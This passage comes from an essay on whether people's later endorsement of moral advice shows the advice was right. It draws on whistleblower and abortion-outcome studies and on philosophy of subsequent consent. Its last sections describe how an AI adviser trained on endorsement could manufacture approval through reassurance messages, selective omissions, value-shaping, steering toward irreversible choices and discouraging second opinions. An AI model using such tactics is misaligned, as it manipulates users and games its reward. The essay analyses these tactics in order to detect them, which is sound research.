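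If those figures held for whistleblowers in general, they would be the clearest case of people endorsing a decision that had made their lives worse. But Soeken gives neither the number of people surveyed nor the share who answered. A survey like this also tends to reach people who still think of themselves as whistleblowers. Someone who reported a fraud, bitterly regretted it and never spoke of it again is much harder to find, and so is someone whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem. Respondents may also say they would do it again because that is the admirable answer, especially when they know the person asking is on their side.

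*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) gives a fuller account of a better-defined group. US law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of what the government recovers. The researchers identified 42 people behind 17 such cases against drug companies, all settled between 2001 and 2009, and interviewed 26 of them.

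Twenty-two of the 26 whistleblowers had worked for the company they reported. Eighteen of these employees described pressure from the company, ranging from being given remote sales territories to being threatened or fired, and for at least eight the financial consequences were devastating. Six reported divorce, severe strain in their marriage or other family conflict. Thirteen of the whistleblowers had health problems they blamed on stress, such as panic attacks, insomnia and shingles. The cases took nearly five years on average. The median payment was $3 million after legal fees and tax, but by the end only two of the 22 employees still worked in the industry.

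Whether these people endorsed what they had done depends on how one reads their answers. Twenty-two of the 26 felt it had been important for ethical, psychological or spiritual reasons. Yet the prevailing view was that the benefits hadn't been worth the personal sacrifice, and one man said ruefully that he should have taken the bribe. The two views are compatible, just as Ana can say that keeping her promise was right but bad for her.

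Kesselheim and colleagues also asked participants what advice they would give to others, and the replies suggest adding that question to the four about Ana. Some said to go ahead for the right reasons and expect no money. Others said not to do it at all, and one recommended finding a new job and posting the documents anonymously unless you could handle five years of turmoil. Someone who says "I wouldn't advise anybody to do it" may still endorse their own decision, because people often accept a burden themselves that they would hesitate to put on a stranger. But their advice to others may be more relevant than that endorsement for judging an adviser, because the adviser is recommending the burden to somebody else.

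All of these cases had succeeded. The researchers think that people whose cases failed may have fared worse, and that a wish to sound respectable may have shaped some answers, such as those about motives. All 26 people denied having done it for the money. Four of them had never worked for the companies, and they reported none of the same personal problems. If these four had stood by their decision as firmly as the employees did, that would have counted against the idea that people endorse a sacrifice because it hurt, but four people are far too few to test it.

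### Worse off than whom?

Neither study shows that reporting wrongdoing caused the distress, since both lack a comparison group. van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues (2018), in *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers*, supplied one. They gave standard questionnaires to 27 Dutch whistleblowers and compared them with 135 members of a national survey panel, matched on sex, age, education and household. Severe mental health problems, defined as a score in the worst fifth of everyone in the study, affected 44.4% of the whistleblowers and 7.4% of the matched group. (The paper's table gives a count of 19 people for the matched group, which would be 14%, but the odds ratio beside it fits 7.4%.)

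In the paper, 85% of the whistleblowers had severe or very severe symptoms on at least one of five scales, which covered anxiety, depression, agoraphobia, distrust of others and poor sleep. "Severe" here means scoring in the top 20% of the general population, and each person had five chances to do so. If the scales were unrelated, 67% of ordinary people would qualify on at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). If the same people scored in the top 20% on every scale, only 20% would qualify. Since anxiety, depression and bad sleep tend to go together, the true share is somewhere between 20% and 67%. The whistleblowers were therefore clearly worse off than the general population, though by less than one might assume from the 85% alone.

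The researchers recruited all 27 whistleblowers through two organisations that advise whistleblowers, and people who need advice are more likely to be struggling. One organisation invited 31 people, and 16 took part. The researchers measured everyone's health only once, so nobody knows how the whistleblowers were doing before they found the misconduct. They asked how reporting it had affected people's work, income and relationships, but not whether people thought reporting it had been right.

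The matched group is also the wrong comparison for judging the decision because, as far as anyone knows, its members had never discovered misconduct at work. Ben's alternative to confessing was to keep sitting opposite his partner, knowing about the mistake. Whistleblowers should be compared with people who found something wrong and kept quiet, but almost no study of whistleblowers has included them.

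*Reporting Misconduct* (McDonald, 1999) is an exception. The Nurses Board of Western Australia sent McDonald's questionnaire to 500 nurses chosen at random from its register, and she analysed replies from 95 who had come across misconduct at work. Seventy called themselves whistleblowers and 25 did not.

| | Whistleblowers (70) | Non-whistleblowers (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Any emotional problem | 94% | 92% |
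| Any physical problem | 70% | 64% |
| Guilt | 17% | 28% |
| Shame | 3% | 12% |
| Felt their personal values had deteriorated | 1% | 12% |

The gap in distress that looked large in the Dutch study almost disappears in McDonald's. This is partly because she offered a list of 56 emotional problems, and nearly anyone who has had a bad time at work could tick one. But her results also suggest that finding misconduct is stressful whether or not one reports it. The whistleblowers differed from the non-whistleblowers in the damage to their working lives. Colleagues treated 14% of the whistleblowers as traitors, and employers sent 9% to a counsellor or psychiatrist. Neither happened to any of the non-whistleblowers.

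Guilt, shame and lost values are closer to a moral verdict than insomnia is, and all three were more common among the nurses who hadn't blown the whistle. But the groups were so small that the 95% interval for the 11-point difference in guilt runs from about −9 to 31 points, so chance could explain it. Only 20% of the nurses replied. Most of the 25 who hadn't blown the whistle hadn't been entirely silent either, since they had spoken to the wrongdoer and told a superior in confidence. And feeling guilty isn't the same as thinking one did wrong, as the lorry driver showed. McDonald's figures are a reason to ask people who kept quiet whether they stand by that choice, but we can't infer their answer from the figures.

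### When circumstances made the choice

The Turnaway Study, run by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, followed people who received an abortion and people who were denied one. People disagree deeply about abortion, and the study cannot settle whether it is right or wrong. It matters here only for what it shows about retrospective endorsement and measured wellbeing.

Between 2008 and 2010, the researchers recruited nearly 1,000 women who had sought an abortion at 30 US clinics. Some were just under their clinic's gestational limit and had the abortion, while others were just over it and were turned away. The researchers interviewed them by phone a week later and then every six months for five years. The women weren't randomly assigned, but the two groups differed by only a few weeks of pregnancy, which makes them more alike than women who wanted an abortion and women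 who didn't.

In 2017, Antonia Biggs and colleagues reported that a week after going to the clinic, the women who had been turned away had more symptoms of anxiety, lower self-esteem and lower life satisfaction than those who had had an abortion, but similar levels of depression. The groups converged, mostly within the first year, and stayed close for the rest of the five years. In other papers from the same study, researchers reported that the women turned away had more financial hardship for several years, which scales of mood and self-esteem don't measure.

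In 2020 and 2021, Corinne Rocca and colleagues reported the women's own judgements. Among those who had an abortion, an estimated 97.5% said at one week that it had been the right decision, and 99% said so at five years. Among those turned away, about 65% said at one week that they still wished they could have had the abortion. That fell to 12% after the birth and 4% by five years.

On average, neither measure separated the two groups by the end. Most women in each group had come to accept what had happened to them, although the outcomes were opposite. The two figures aren't quite comparable, though, because the women who had an abortion were judging their own decision, while those who were turned away were asked whether they still wished they had had one. A woman could stop wishing for the abortion because she loved her child and still think the clinic should have let her have it. Asking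 Ana whether she wishes the boy lived elsewhere would likewise not show whether she thinks the decision was right.

The results depended heavily on when the interviews took place. Life satisfaction was lower in one group after one week, but there was almost no difference between the groups after two years. Wishes changed even more, from 65% to 4%, while the judgement that the abortion had been right barely changed. This is a reason to avoid a fixed rule for how long to wait before asking, because the answers to two questions can settle at very different speeds, even in the same sample.

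Critics of the study question whether its participants were representative. About 38% of the eligible women agreed to take part, and some of those dropped out over the years. If women who expected to feel worse were less willing to be interviewed about it twice a year, the 99% figure is too high. If only 80% of those who declined would have called the abortion right, for example, the figure for all eligible women would be about 87%, which is still a large majority but leaves room for many more unhappy women. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the percentages, provided that the women who declined were similar in both groups.

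### Hearing and telling painful truths

Ben's adviser had to guess what confessing would do to him. Emma Levine and Taya Cohen tested how well people make such guesses in experiments published in 2018. In one, they asked some people to be completely honest in every conversation for three days, others to be kind, and a third group to pay attention to how they communicated. Another group predicted how following each instruction would feel. They expected honesty to be much less pleasant, and to do more harm to their relationships, than it did. The same thing happened when people answered personal and awkward questions with someone close to them, or gave that person negative feedback.

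These results matter for when ratings are collected, because people who rate honest advice in advance will tend to mark it down for harm that never happens. But the stakes were far smaller than Ben's. Three days of honesty mostly produces remarks about cooking and weekend plans, and people who could choose their words could also avoid saying anything that would have ended a friendship. The main results cover enjoyment, closeness to others and how meaningful the experience felt, but not whether people later thought any particular truth should have been told.

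For the partner, hearing a confession is more like taking a genetic test. Huntington's disease is incurable and gradually destroys movement and thought, usually from middle age. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. In 1992, Sandi Wiggins and colleagues reported on 135 people in a Canadian testing programme. Thirty-seven learned that their risk was higher than they had thought, and 58 that it was lower. The other 40 had an uninformative result or chose not to take the test.

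A year later, the people with bad news were less depressed and had higher wellbeing than the people with no news. This may be because even a terrible truth is easier to live with than uncertainty. But the programme gave everyone counselling, and people who volunteer for such a test probably expect to cope with the result. Some of the 40 people with no news had decided against the test, perhaps because they were more anxious to begin with.

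Some people can come to harm even when the average outcome is good. In 1999, Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues gathered reports on 4,527 people tested for Huntington's disease around the world and found that 44 of them, about 1%, had afterwards attempted suicide, died by suicide or gone into a psychiatric hospital. Few moral advisers would dismiss a risk like that. Ben's partner also never asked to be told anything. He may be glad to know about the books, but a study of people who chose to be tested can't show that he will be.

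### Dax Cowart

In all these cases except the clinics' refusals, people were judging their own choices, whereas Dax Cowart was judging what others had done to him. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas killed his father and burned about two-thirds of Cowart's body. He lost his sight and most of the use of his hands. He repeatedly asked to be allowed to die, and a psychiatrist found him competent to decide, but his doctors kept treating him for more than a year, with procedures he described as torture.

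He survived, trained as a lawyer, married, and said that he enjoyed his life. He also argued until his death in 2019 that the doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will. He later said that even knowing how well things would go, he would want to make the choice himself and not be forced through the same pain again.

A life-satisfaction survey in, say, 1995 would have indicated that Cowart's treatment was a success, though the size of the benefit is unclear because the alternative was death, which has no score to subtract. Cowart knew he was happy but still objected to the treatment because the decision belonged to him, and how he felt in 1995 had no bearing on that.

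His case shows that someone can be thriving and well informed, have had decades to reflect, and still refuse to endorse the act that made that life possible. It can't show how often people answer as he did, since he is only one man and is well known partly because his answer is so surprising. Many lesser-known former patients may have fought their treatment and now be grateful for it.

The table sets the results side by side. "Cannot tell" means that only one of the two measures features in the main results.

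| Study | Wellbeing | Endorsement | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt, important decisions | Higher after a change, clearly so only at six months | Higher after a change at two months, not asked at six | Yes, but at different dates |
| Levitt, less important decisions | No clear effect | Higher after a change | No |
| Soeken's survey, in OpEdNews | 86% report emotional harm | Virtually all would do it again | No |
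| Kesselheim and colleagues | 13 of 26 report stress-related illness | 22 of 26 call it important, but most say the payoff wasn't worth the cost | Depends on the question |
| van der Velden and colleagues | 44% have severe problems, against 7% of matched controls | Not asked | Cannot tell |
| McDonald | Emotional problems equally common in both groups | Only indirect signs, such as guilt | Cannot tell |
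| Turnaway Study | Groups differ at first, then converge | High acceptance of opposite outcomes | Yes, in that neither separates the groups by five years |
| Levine and Cohen | Honesty pleasanter than predicted | No verdict on a decision | Cannot tell |
| Wiggins and colleagues | Better after bad news than after no news | No verdict on the test | Cannot tell |
| Dax Cowart | Good, by his own account | Rejects the treatment | No |

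## Whether being glad afterwards shows that the advice was right

Dax Cowart enjoyed the life his doctors had saved, but he never accepted that they were right to save it against his will. Most people, however, infer that advice was right if the person who took it is glad afterwards. If Ana is glad a year later that she took the boy in, it seems to follow that her adviser told her the right thing. Advisers also use this inference in advance, whenever they tell someone who is hesitating, "You'll be glad you did it."

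Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an evening when she could either work on a philosophy paper or go to a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad the next day that she did, and concludes that she should work. This reasoning looks excellent, but she then gives other cases with the same form.

In one case, a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that motherhood would be easier later and that a baby now would make it much harder to get a good education. She also knows that if she has the baby, she will love it and won't wish she had waited. She concludes that she should have a baby now.

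In another example, parents are deciding whether to give their deaf baby, Stevie, a cochlear implant, a surgically fitted device that would help him to perceive speech. If they decline, deafness will shape his friendships, interests and character. They will love the man he becomes and won't wish he were someone else, so they conclude that they should decline.

Harman thinks both conclusions are wrong. Few people would defend the girl's conclusion, but many deaf people would dispute the claim that Stevie would be better off hearing. Harman's main argument does not depend on that claim, because the girl's case has the same form and is enough to show that something has gone wrong in the reasoning.

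Harman uses "glad" to mean that someone prefers, all things considered, what happened to what would have happened otherwise. This doesn't require feeling happy, so Ana can be glad while she is exhausted and rates her life 5 out of 10.

### Reflection for Desires

Harman suggests that a general principle lies behind this kind of reasoning, and calls it *Reflection for Desires*. In plain words:

**If you have good reason to expect that you will later prefer something, that this preference will be reasonable, and that you will be no worse placed to judge than you are now, then you should prefer it now.**

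The conditions exclude some easy counterexamples. A drug might make someone delighted with a series of terrible decisions, including the decision to take it, but that delight would be unreasonable. An explorer might be glad she went on an expensive expedition because misleading evidence had convinced her that she had made a great discovery. Expecting to be glad in either of these ways is not a reason to take the drug or go on the expedition.

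The girl's case meets the conditions. As a mother, she will know more about motherhood than she does at fourteen, and it is reasonable for a mother to prefer a world with her child in it. The principle therefore implies that, if she is about to have a baby, she should already prefer to have it now.

Part of the principle's appeal comes from a similar principle about beliefs. If you knew that tomorrow, with better evidence, you would reasonably think rain on Saturday was 80% likely, you might as well think so today. It makes sense to treat your later self as an expert here because you are both trying to get the same thing right, and Saturday's weather doesn't depend on which of you is judging it.

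Preferences are different because they can reasonably change even if nobody has learned anything or become a better judge. Once the girl has a child, her love makes it reasonable to prefer that the child exists, even if she admits that waiting would have been wiser. At fourteen she has no child to love, so she can't use that love as a reason, even though she can foresee it.

People also grow attached to who they have become. Harman imagines joining the army reserves in peacetime. She now doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority, but the army would make her tough and respectful, and she would come to value the change. She thinks this later approval gives her no reason to join. Ben might become someone who can't imagine having kept the mistake in the books to himself. He could reasonably be glad of that, but his gladness would partly reflect how confessing had changed him.

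Ana may say that she can't imagine the house without the boy. Carla, who took in her neighbour's son on the mistaken advice that she had to, may say the same. They could love the boys equally and be equally glad, even though only Ana had made a promise.

### Glad either way

If the girl waits and has a son in her twenties, she will love him and be glad that she waited, since otherwise he wouldn't exist. Reasoning from future gladness then supports both having a baby now and waiting. If a person would be glad whichever way they chose, their gladness can't be a reason to prefer either choice.

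Now suppose Ana had refused. The boy goes to live with his aunt, and Ana moves to another city, where she meets the man she marries. She wouldn't want to undo that. She might also come to believe that refusing was right, because she would have been a poor guardian and told her friend so while he could still make other plans. If she would have endorsed either choice, we can't tell from her "yes" which one was right. Something like this may have happened in the Turnaway Study, where the two groups had opposite outcomes and most women in each group came to accept theirs.

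Harman argues that someone who would be glad of either choice can still choose wrongly. The girl would be glad either way, but having a baby at fourteen would still be a mistake. Asking which choice would leave her *more* glad doesn't help either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, and Mary knows she shouldn't have one. But if she did, she would be more intensely glad of it than she would ever be of stopping at four, because prudence rarely moves people as much as love does.

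Mary's case matters if advisers are rewarded for how warmly people later endorse the advice. An adviser rewarded this way would learn to recommend choices that create attachments, such as having the baby or taking in the boy, whether or not those choices were wise or owed to anyone.

Researchers could look for this problem by questioning people who took the other course. Suppose 1,000 people have made a promise like Ana's. An adviser tells a random half to keep it and tells the rest that they may decline. Everyone in the first group keeps the promise, and everyone in the second declines. A year later, 90% of those who kept it say they were right, as do 85% of those who declined. If only one course was right, at least 85% of the people who took the wrong one say they were right. By the rule for weighing evidence given earlier, if we had started with a 50% chance that one of these people chose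 well, hearing them say they were right would change that chance by less than two percentage points.

Even if only 30% of those who declined had endorsed their choice, the gap between the two groups might not be evidence for keeping the promise. Effort justification could also produce it, because people who kept the promise had a hard year and have a reason to see it as worthwhile.

### From being glad to judging

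Harman's argument is about preferences, but Ana's endorsement is a judgement that the advice was right. Harman doesn't reject the principle about beliefs. Ana's growing fondness for the boy doesn't change whether she was right to keep her promise, so a well-informed later judgement about it could deserve some deference even though her later preference doesn't. Researchers therefore have good reason to ask her whether she did right rather than whether she is glad.

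However, people easily mistake one for the other. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) discusses this mistake in a reply to the philosopher L. A. Paul. Paul had argued that nobody can rationally decide to become a parent by imagining what it would be like, because people can't know that until they have a child. Harman replies that they can often imagine much of it and ask other people about the rest. If everyone who has opened a mysterious box says it gave them an amazing experience, and their lives do seem more fulfilling since, it can be rational to open it without knowing what is inside.

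Parents' testimony is harder to rely on than that of people who have opened a box, because parents love their children. A father may wrongly infer, from the fact that he doesn't wish his son away, that his life is better than it would have been without him. Harman therefore recommends asking people for their reasons. If the father's main reason is that he would otherwise not have had his son, his testimony is weak evidence about whether parenthood improved his life. If he has thought about what he gained, what he gave up and how he would otherwise have lived, this reason to doubt him doesn't apply.

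Some people distinguish, without prompting, between being glad of the outcome and thinking the choice was right. In one of Harman's examples, a woman who became a mother in her teens says that she is glad she had her son, that she shouldn't have had a child so young, and that she wouldn't recommend it to anyone. A researcher could prompt Ana to make the same distinction by asking what she would tell another woman who has made such a promise about a boy she barely knows. Ana couldn't appeal to a love like her own, because the other woman doesn't love the boy yet.

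Even careful testimony of this kind covers only part of what an adviser needs to know. Harman is mostly concerned with how good a way of life is for the person living it. Someone who has looked after a friend's child knows what the broken nights are like and may have found unexpected rewards in them, but she isn't necessarily a better judge than anyone else of how binding a promise is.

### Comparing the possible futures

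Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, draws a different lesson from cases like Stevie's. She considers decisions that people make for others, especially their children, and defend by saying "you'll be glad I did it". Her most striking example, taken from the journalist A. J. Liebling, is an old clown from the Fratellini family who told French television viewers that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown seems to have endorsed what his father did, but that hardly shows the father was justified.

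Howard thinks reasoning of this kind goes wrong because it considers only one future. She proposes that someone's expected attitudes can justify a decision if they would reasonably be glad you had made it *and* would reasonably have regretted it if you hadn't. Here is how her comparison works in four cases:

| Decision | Attitude if it happens | Attitude if it doesn't | What the comparison supports |
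|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | Glad | Regret | Working |
| Declining Stevie's implant | Glad | Glad | Neither choice |
| Sending Milo to school | Regret | Regret | Neither choice |
| Breaking the clown's legs | Glad, but suspect | Glad | Leaving them alone |

(Milo is the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth* who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out.)

The clown's gladness is suspect because it may be an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms, without noticing, to fit the few options they have left. His father set out to reduce those options. The father can't tell in advance whether his son will truly value the walk or only talk himself into it because he can't do much else. If he leaves the boy's legs alone, he has no such reason to doubt his son's later gladness.

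Where the comparison supports neither choice, Howard concludes that the decision needs other grounds, not that both choices are fine. Harman treats the prediction that you'll be glad as a good reason to believe that you should act, unless something defeats it, such as an attachment. Howard thinks this prediction supports nothing by itself. You might be glad to have worked on your paper, and equally glad to have spent the evening with an old friend, even though neither would change who you are.

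Howard's rule is the safer default for judging moral advisers, because people can approve of whatever they did even when no attachment is involved. Levitt's coin-toss study is about as close as real data come to her comparison, because his estimates compare how people judged a change with how they would have judged staying put. This is better evidence than the approval of people who changed would be on its own.

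But the comparison could also go badly wrong in a case like Ben's. Suppose he was right to confess, but losing the firm leaves him so bitter that he wishes he hadn't. If he had kept quiet, he would have been glad every year that nobody had found out. Comparing his two futures would favour silence. Harman considers a similar principle, that you should do what you would be glad to have done and would regret not doing. She leaves open whether it is true, because there might be reasonable aversions as well as reasonable attachments, and they could make someone regret the right choice.

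Howard can reply that neither of Ben's attitudes is reasonable, since both ignore what he owes his partner. But to say that, we already have to know a good deal about what he owes. The comparison helps most when the person choosing bears most of the consequences, as with the paper, and much less when someone else does, as is common with moral advice.

Howard limits her account in a related way. If John will be glad of a surprise party, that may show that the party is an acceptable way to treat John, but not that his friends should hold it, because his husband may have been planning to cook him a birthday dinner. Ana's attitudes could likewise show, at most, that her adviser treated *her* acceptably, and her friend might still have a complaint.

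### Consent after the fact

An adviser may use the recipient's later approval to defend how they treated the recipient. Philosophers call such approval *subsequent consent* when it is offered to justify an earlier intervention. Suppose Ben's adviser believed that Ben would never confess unless he was frightened, and told him falsely that his partner had hired an auditor. Ben confesses. A year later he learns of the lie and says he doesn't mind. The adviser might claim that this makes the lie acceptable.

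The modern debate began with Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin of the endorsement constraint). His *Paternalism* (1972) discusses parents who restrict their children for the children's own good. It describes such restrictions as a wager on "the child's subsequent recognition of the wisdom of his restrictions" (quoted in Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, 2009). Dworkin meant this "future-oriented consent" as a moral limit on what parents may do.

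Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) made actual consent the basis of a general theory. The theory covers coercive interference meant mainly to protect or promote the welfare of the person interfered with. Under her conditions, as quoted in Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), the person must consent explicitly, before or after the interference, or be disposed afterwards to do so if asked or told a relevant fact. Carter excluded consent that comes from a distortion of the person's mind, as in brainwashing.

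Chwang sets out several problems that her critics raised. Van De Veer found it mysterious that consent on Friday could waive a right that someone still had on Monday. He also pointed out that lightning might kill the person before they could consent, which would make the rightness of the intervention a matter of luck. Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what happens when people keep changing their minds. Ben, for example, might be grateful in spring, resentful by autumn and grateful again the following year.

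Both critics also directed their objections at gratitude. Van De Veer imagined a gang of hoodlums who knock you out, so that you miss a plane that later explodes. You would be grateful to have missed the plane, but they were still wrong to hit you. Chwang agrees about the hoodlums but replies that gratitude isn't consent. In his own example, a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled inside the bag. You can be glad that the bag went into the water and still demand that the prankster pay for it.

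According to Chwang, consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense that you give up any right to seek compensation or press charges. You can do this without wanting the thing, as when you agree to eat at a restaurant that your friend likes and you don't. You can also take this attitude afterwards. When a student cited a draft of Chwang's paper and only then asked permission, he didn't mind, though he had no wish to see it cited.

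An endorsement survey could easily confuse being glad of an outcome with approving of how it was brought about. Cowart was glad to be alive but still held the treatment against his doctors, much as the owner of the bag can be glad about the scorpion and still ask for compensation. Ben could be glad he confessed and still want an apology for the lie about the auditor.

Chwang answers most of the other objections by arguing that they apply equally to consent given in advance:

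- **Luck.** A surgeon can be tricked into believing that a patient agreed to an operation. If we judge by the facts, bad luck can defeat either kind of consent. If we judge by what the person acting could reasonably expect, it defeats neither.
- **Changing one's mind.** A patient might refuse while sober and agree while drunk a moment before the operation, so the latest answer isn't always the one that counts.
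- **Sex.** Critics object that subsequent consent would excuse rape if the victim later came to accept it. Chwang replies that sex needs special rules, since a refusal at the time overrides even consent given the day before.

These replies show that subsequent consent is coherent and that some of its problems are familiar, but not that it can do everything prior consent can.

### Consent that the intervener produced

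The hardest objection is that a scientist could apparently make anything he did to people permissible by brainwashing them into approving of it afterwards. Carter excludes distorted consent, which deals with the clear cases, but we still need to know what counts as distortion.

Chwang answers that if the person had an opinion before the brainwashing, that opinion counts for more. For people who never had one, such as children raised in a cult, he looks at how the consent came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's own reasoning, whereas a man pulled back from an unsafe bridge can judge for himself whether he minds. But ordinary parents also instil the values by which their children later approve of their upbringing, and Chwang admits that he hasn't worked out which causes of consent are legitimate.

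Howard suggests part of an answer in discussing an example from John Rawls. A psychiatrist gives a patient shock therapy that replaces one of her philosophical beliefs, and the patient later approves of both the new belief and the therapy. If the psychiatrist can say only that she approves *because* he treated her, he has explained her approval without justifying the treatment. Howard thinks later approval can count for something if the person can defend their new values independently of how they came to hold them.

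That is an improvement, but a well-trained convert can defend her new values fluently. Suppose Ben's adviser sends him a true story every week about someone whose honesty benefited them, and never mentions anyone whose honesty ruined them. Ben reasons normally throughout, but from evidence the adviser has selected. Neither Chwang's test nor Howard's clearly detects this problem.

Chwang's comparison of later approval with prior consent is also least convincing here. Someone can corrupt either one, but an adviser who relies on later approval has already acted, can keep influencing the recipient until they approve, and may get to choose when to ask. An AI system in daily contact with its users has all of these opportunities.

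### Whether later consent removes the wrong

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues that later approval doesn't show an act was right, even when nobody has manipulated that approval. She describes a viral video in which a woman called Jessica stands at the edge of a cliff, ready for a canyon swing. Earlier that day she had told her boyfriend to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge she begs him not to, but he pushes her, and afterwards she is glad he did. Sun argues that he still wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent.

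Sun's other example is a man who needs surgery on a broken nose and explicitly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon does some anyway, and the man loves the result. In another version, he wakes up upset, but not enough to press charges, and after some years he no longer minds. Sun says Chwang's account implies that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which she finds implausible.

The second version is the better objection. Chwang already accepts that loving your new nose isn't consent, but a man who has stopped minding and wants no compensation seems to meet his definition. Still, someone who gives up a complaint did have one, just as a lender who writes off a loan did make the loan. Chwang also considers calling subsequent consent a kind of forgiveness, which supports Sun, since people normally forgive only what they think was wrong.

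Sun restricts her argument to serious interventions on people's bodies, and allows that consent about property may work differently. So her argument doesn't settle the case of the student who cited a draft, where permission after the fact seems good enough. The lie about the auditor falls between the student's case and the surgeon's. If Ben says he doesn't mind, the adviser may owe him nothing more. But that wouldn't show that the adviser was allowed to lie, or may lie to the next person who asks.

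If Ben comes to resent the advice to confess, that alone doesn't make it bad advice either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If he condemns his rescuers afterwards, they must not interfere again, but the rescue was still justified as long as they didn't know he would object. Ben's consent matters even less to his partner's claims, because he can forgive his adviser but can't waive anything he owes his partner.

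### What makes an endorsement evidence

Ana's "yes" is a useful feedback signal only as evidence that the advice was right, and how useful it is depends largely on her reasons. Harman's argument suggests sorting those reasons by whether they would have counted on the day Ana decided, had she known the facts. "He turned down his sister's offer because he trusted me" would have counted, even if she learned it only later. "I couldn't bear to lose the boy now" would not, because she had no such bond with him then.

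Ana's "yes", however sincere, is also evidence only if she would have answered differently after refusing. Researchers can't observe that answer, but they can ask people who broke similar promises. They can also ask Ana what would have made refusing right. If she names something, such as a willing aunt or a promise her friend had forgotten, they can check whether it was true. If she can't think of anything, her "yes" may be a fixed conviction or a defence of the past year.

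She must also be at least as well placed to judge the advice as she was when she took it. She may not be if she has come to believe something false that the adviser told her. The adviser must also not have produced her approval by controlling what she heard, even if everything she heard was true.

An endorsement that fails one of these tests doesn't show that the advice was bad. Carla's gladness isn't evidence for or against her adviser. A developer who finds that Ana would have endorsed either choice should leave her answer out of the training data rather than enter it as a 0.

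## How an adviser can manufacture endorsement

An AI system trained on endorsement learns to repeat whatever came before Ana's "yes", which could be good advice, a failure to mention the boy's aunt, or a kind message the evening before the survey. *Manufactured endorsement* is approval that comes from the adviser's influence on the recipient rather than from the merit of the advice. It can happen without anyone intending it. If a system sends follow-up messages to only some people, and those people say yes more often, training will lead it to send more messages.

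### Honest advice, comforting advice and a few messages

Suppose a developer tests two ways of answering people like Ben, who have found a mistake that nobody else would notice. The honest advice is to tell the partner. The comforting advice is to let it go, because confessing would only hurt them both. A year later, 70% of the people who got the honest advice endorse it, although it has lowered their wellbeing by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The comforting advice has raised wellbeing by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, but only 60% endorse it, because some still feel they owed their partner the truth.

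The developer then lets the system send follow-up messages to people who got the comforting advice. Every few weeks, the system tells Ben that he spared his partner a lot of needless worry. Endorsement rises to 78%, and we can assume wellbeing stays the same.

| | Endorsement | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 70% | −0.10 |
| Comforting advice | 60% | +0.05 |
| Comforting advice with messages | 78% | +0.05 |

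Training on wellbeing selects the comforting advice whether or not the system can send messages. Training on endorsement selects the honest advice if the system can't send messages, and the comforting advice if it can. The messages don't change the advice itself, and the partners still know nothing about the mistakes.

A sceptic might reply that the system would learn to send messages after honest advice too. The messages won over 18 of every 40 people who would not have endorsed the comforting advice, or 45%. If they also won over 45% of the people who would not have endorsed the honest advice, its endorsement would rise from 70% to 83.5% and it would still win. But its lead would have shrunk from 10 points to 5.5. If the messages win over the same share *c* of the unconvinced in both groups, then:

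**lead with messages = (1 − c) × lead without messages**

As the messages become more persuasive, endorsement depends less on the advice, and a small difference in how well they work after different advice can more easily reverse which advice is endorsed more. The messages may well work better after comforting advice. Ben's partner suspects nothing, so nothing in Ben's life contradicts the message that he did the right thing, whereas someone who confessed and lost the firm is reminded of the loss every morning.

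### Six ways to raise the answer

An adviser can work on Ana's values directly, as well as recommending choices that create attachments, as in Harman's cases. If it told her to refuse, it could spend the year talking about healthy boundaries until she uses the phrase herself. Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, argues that a person's later agreement with an AI's account of them may not be independent evidence, because the person can repeat the AI's suggestions in their own words. Kim is writing about systems that infer people's mental states and reports no experiment, but Ana's "yes" raises the same difficulty. Researchers could look for this influence by asking recipients the same moral questions before the advice and a year later, and checking whether those in closest contact with the adviser changed most. A change wouldn't prove manipulation, since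 a year of caring for a child can change someone's values too.

Ana compares her year with the one she thinks she would otherwise have had, so an adviser can win her endorsement by making refusal look worse. It can do this without lying, by describing a bad care home in detail and never asking about the aunt. Ana may not notice the omission even after she learns the outcome, just as the dishwasher buyer in the RLHS experiments never found out about the cheaper model. Someone who knows the family could read the transcript and list the options that never came up, but Ana herself might struggle to name anything else she could have done.

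**Reassurance before the survey.** Messages like those Ben received give him reasons to approve just as he is forgetting his own. They may also make complaining feel ungrateful. Some reassurance is deserved, because a person who feels terrible after doing the right thing ought to hear that it was right. Reassurance is more suspicious if the adviser is equally warm to people who kept their promises and people who broke them, if the messages cluster just before survey dates, or if endorsement drops when they stop.

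**Steering towards irreversible choices.** In 2002, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported that photography students who had to choose one of their prints to keep liked it more if they couldn't change their minds later. People seem to come to accept what they can't undo. An adviser could exploit this by telling Ana to become the boy's legal guardian at once instead of starting with a six-month trial. A reviewer could count how often the adviser recommends a permanent step when a reversible one would have worked as well. Ben's confession wouldn't count against his adviser, because Ben had no reversible way to tell his partner the truth.

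**Discouraging second opinions.** Ana's sister might tell her that the adviser has been much too hard on her. But if the adviser has already suggested that her sister doesn't take promises seriously, Ana may not ask. Sharma and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on Claude often dismissed therapy or their family as inadequate, and that about a quarter of them had no working support elsewhere. Some avoided other help even though Claude recommended it. An adviser trained on endorsement could gain by dropping that recommendation, so reviewers could check whether each new version refers people to others less often.

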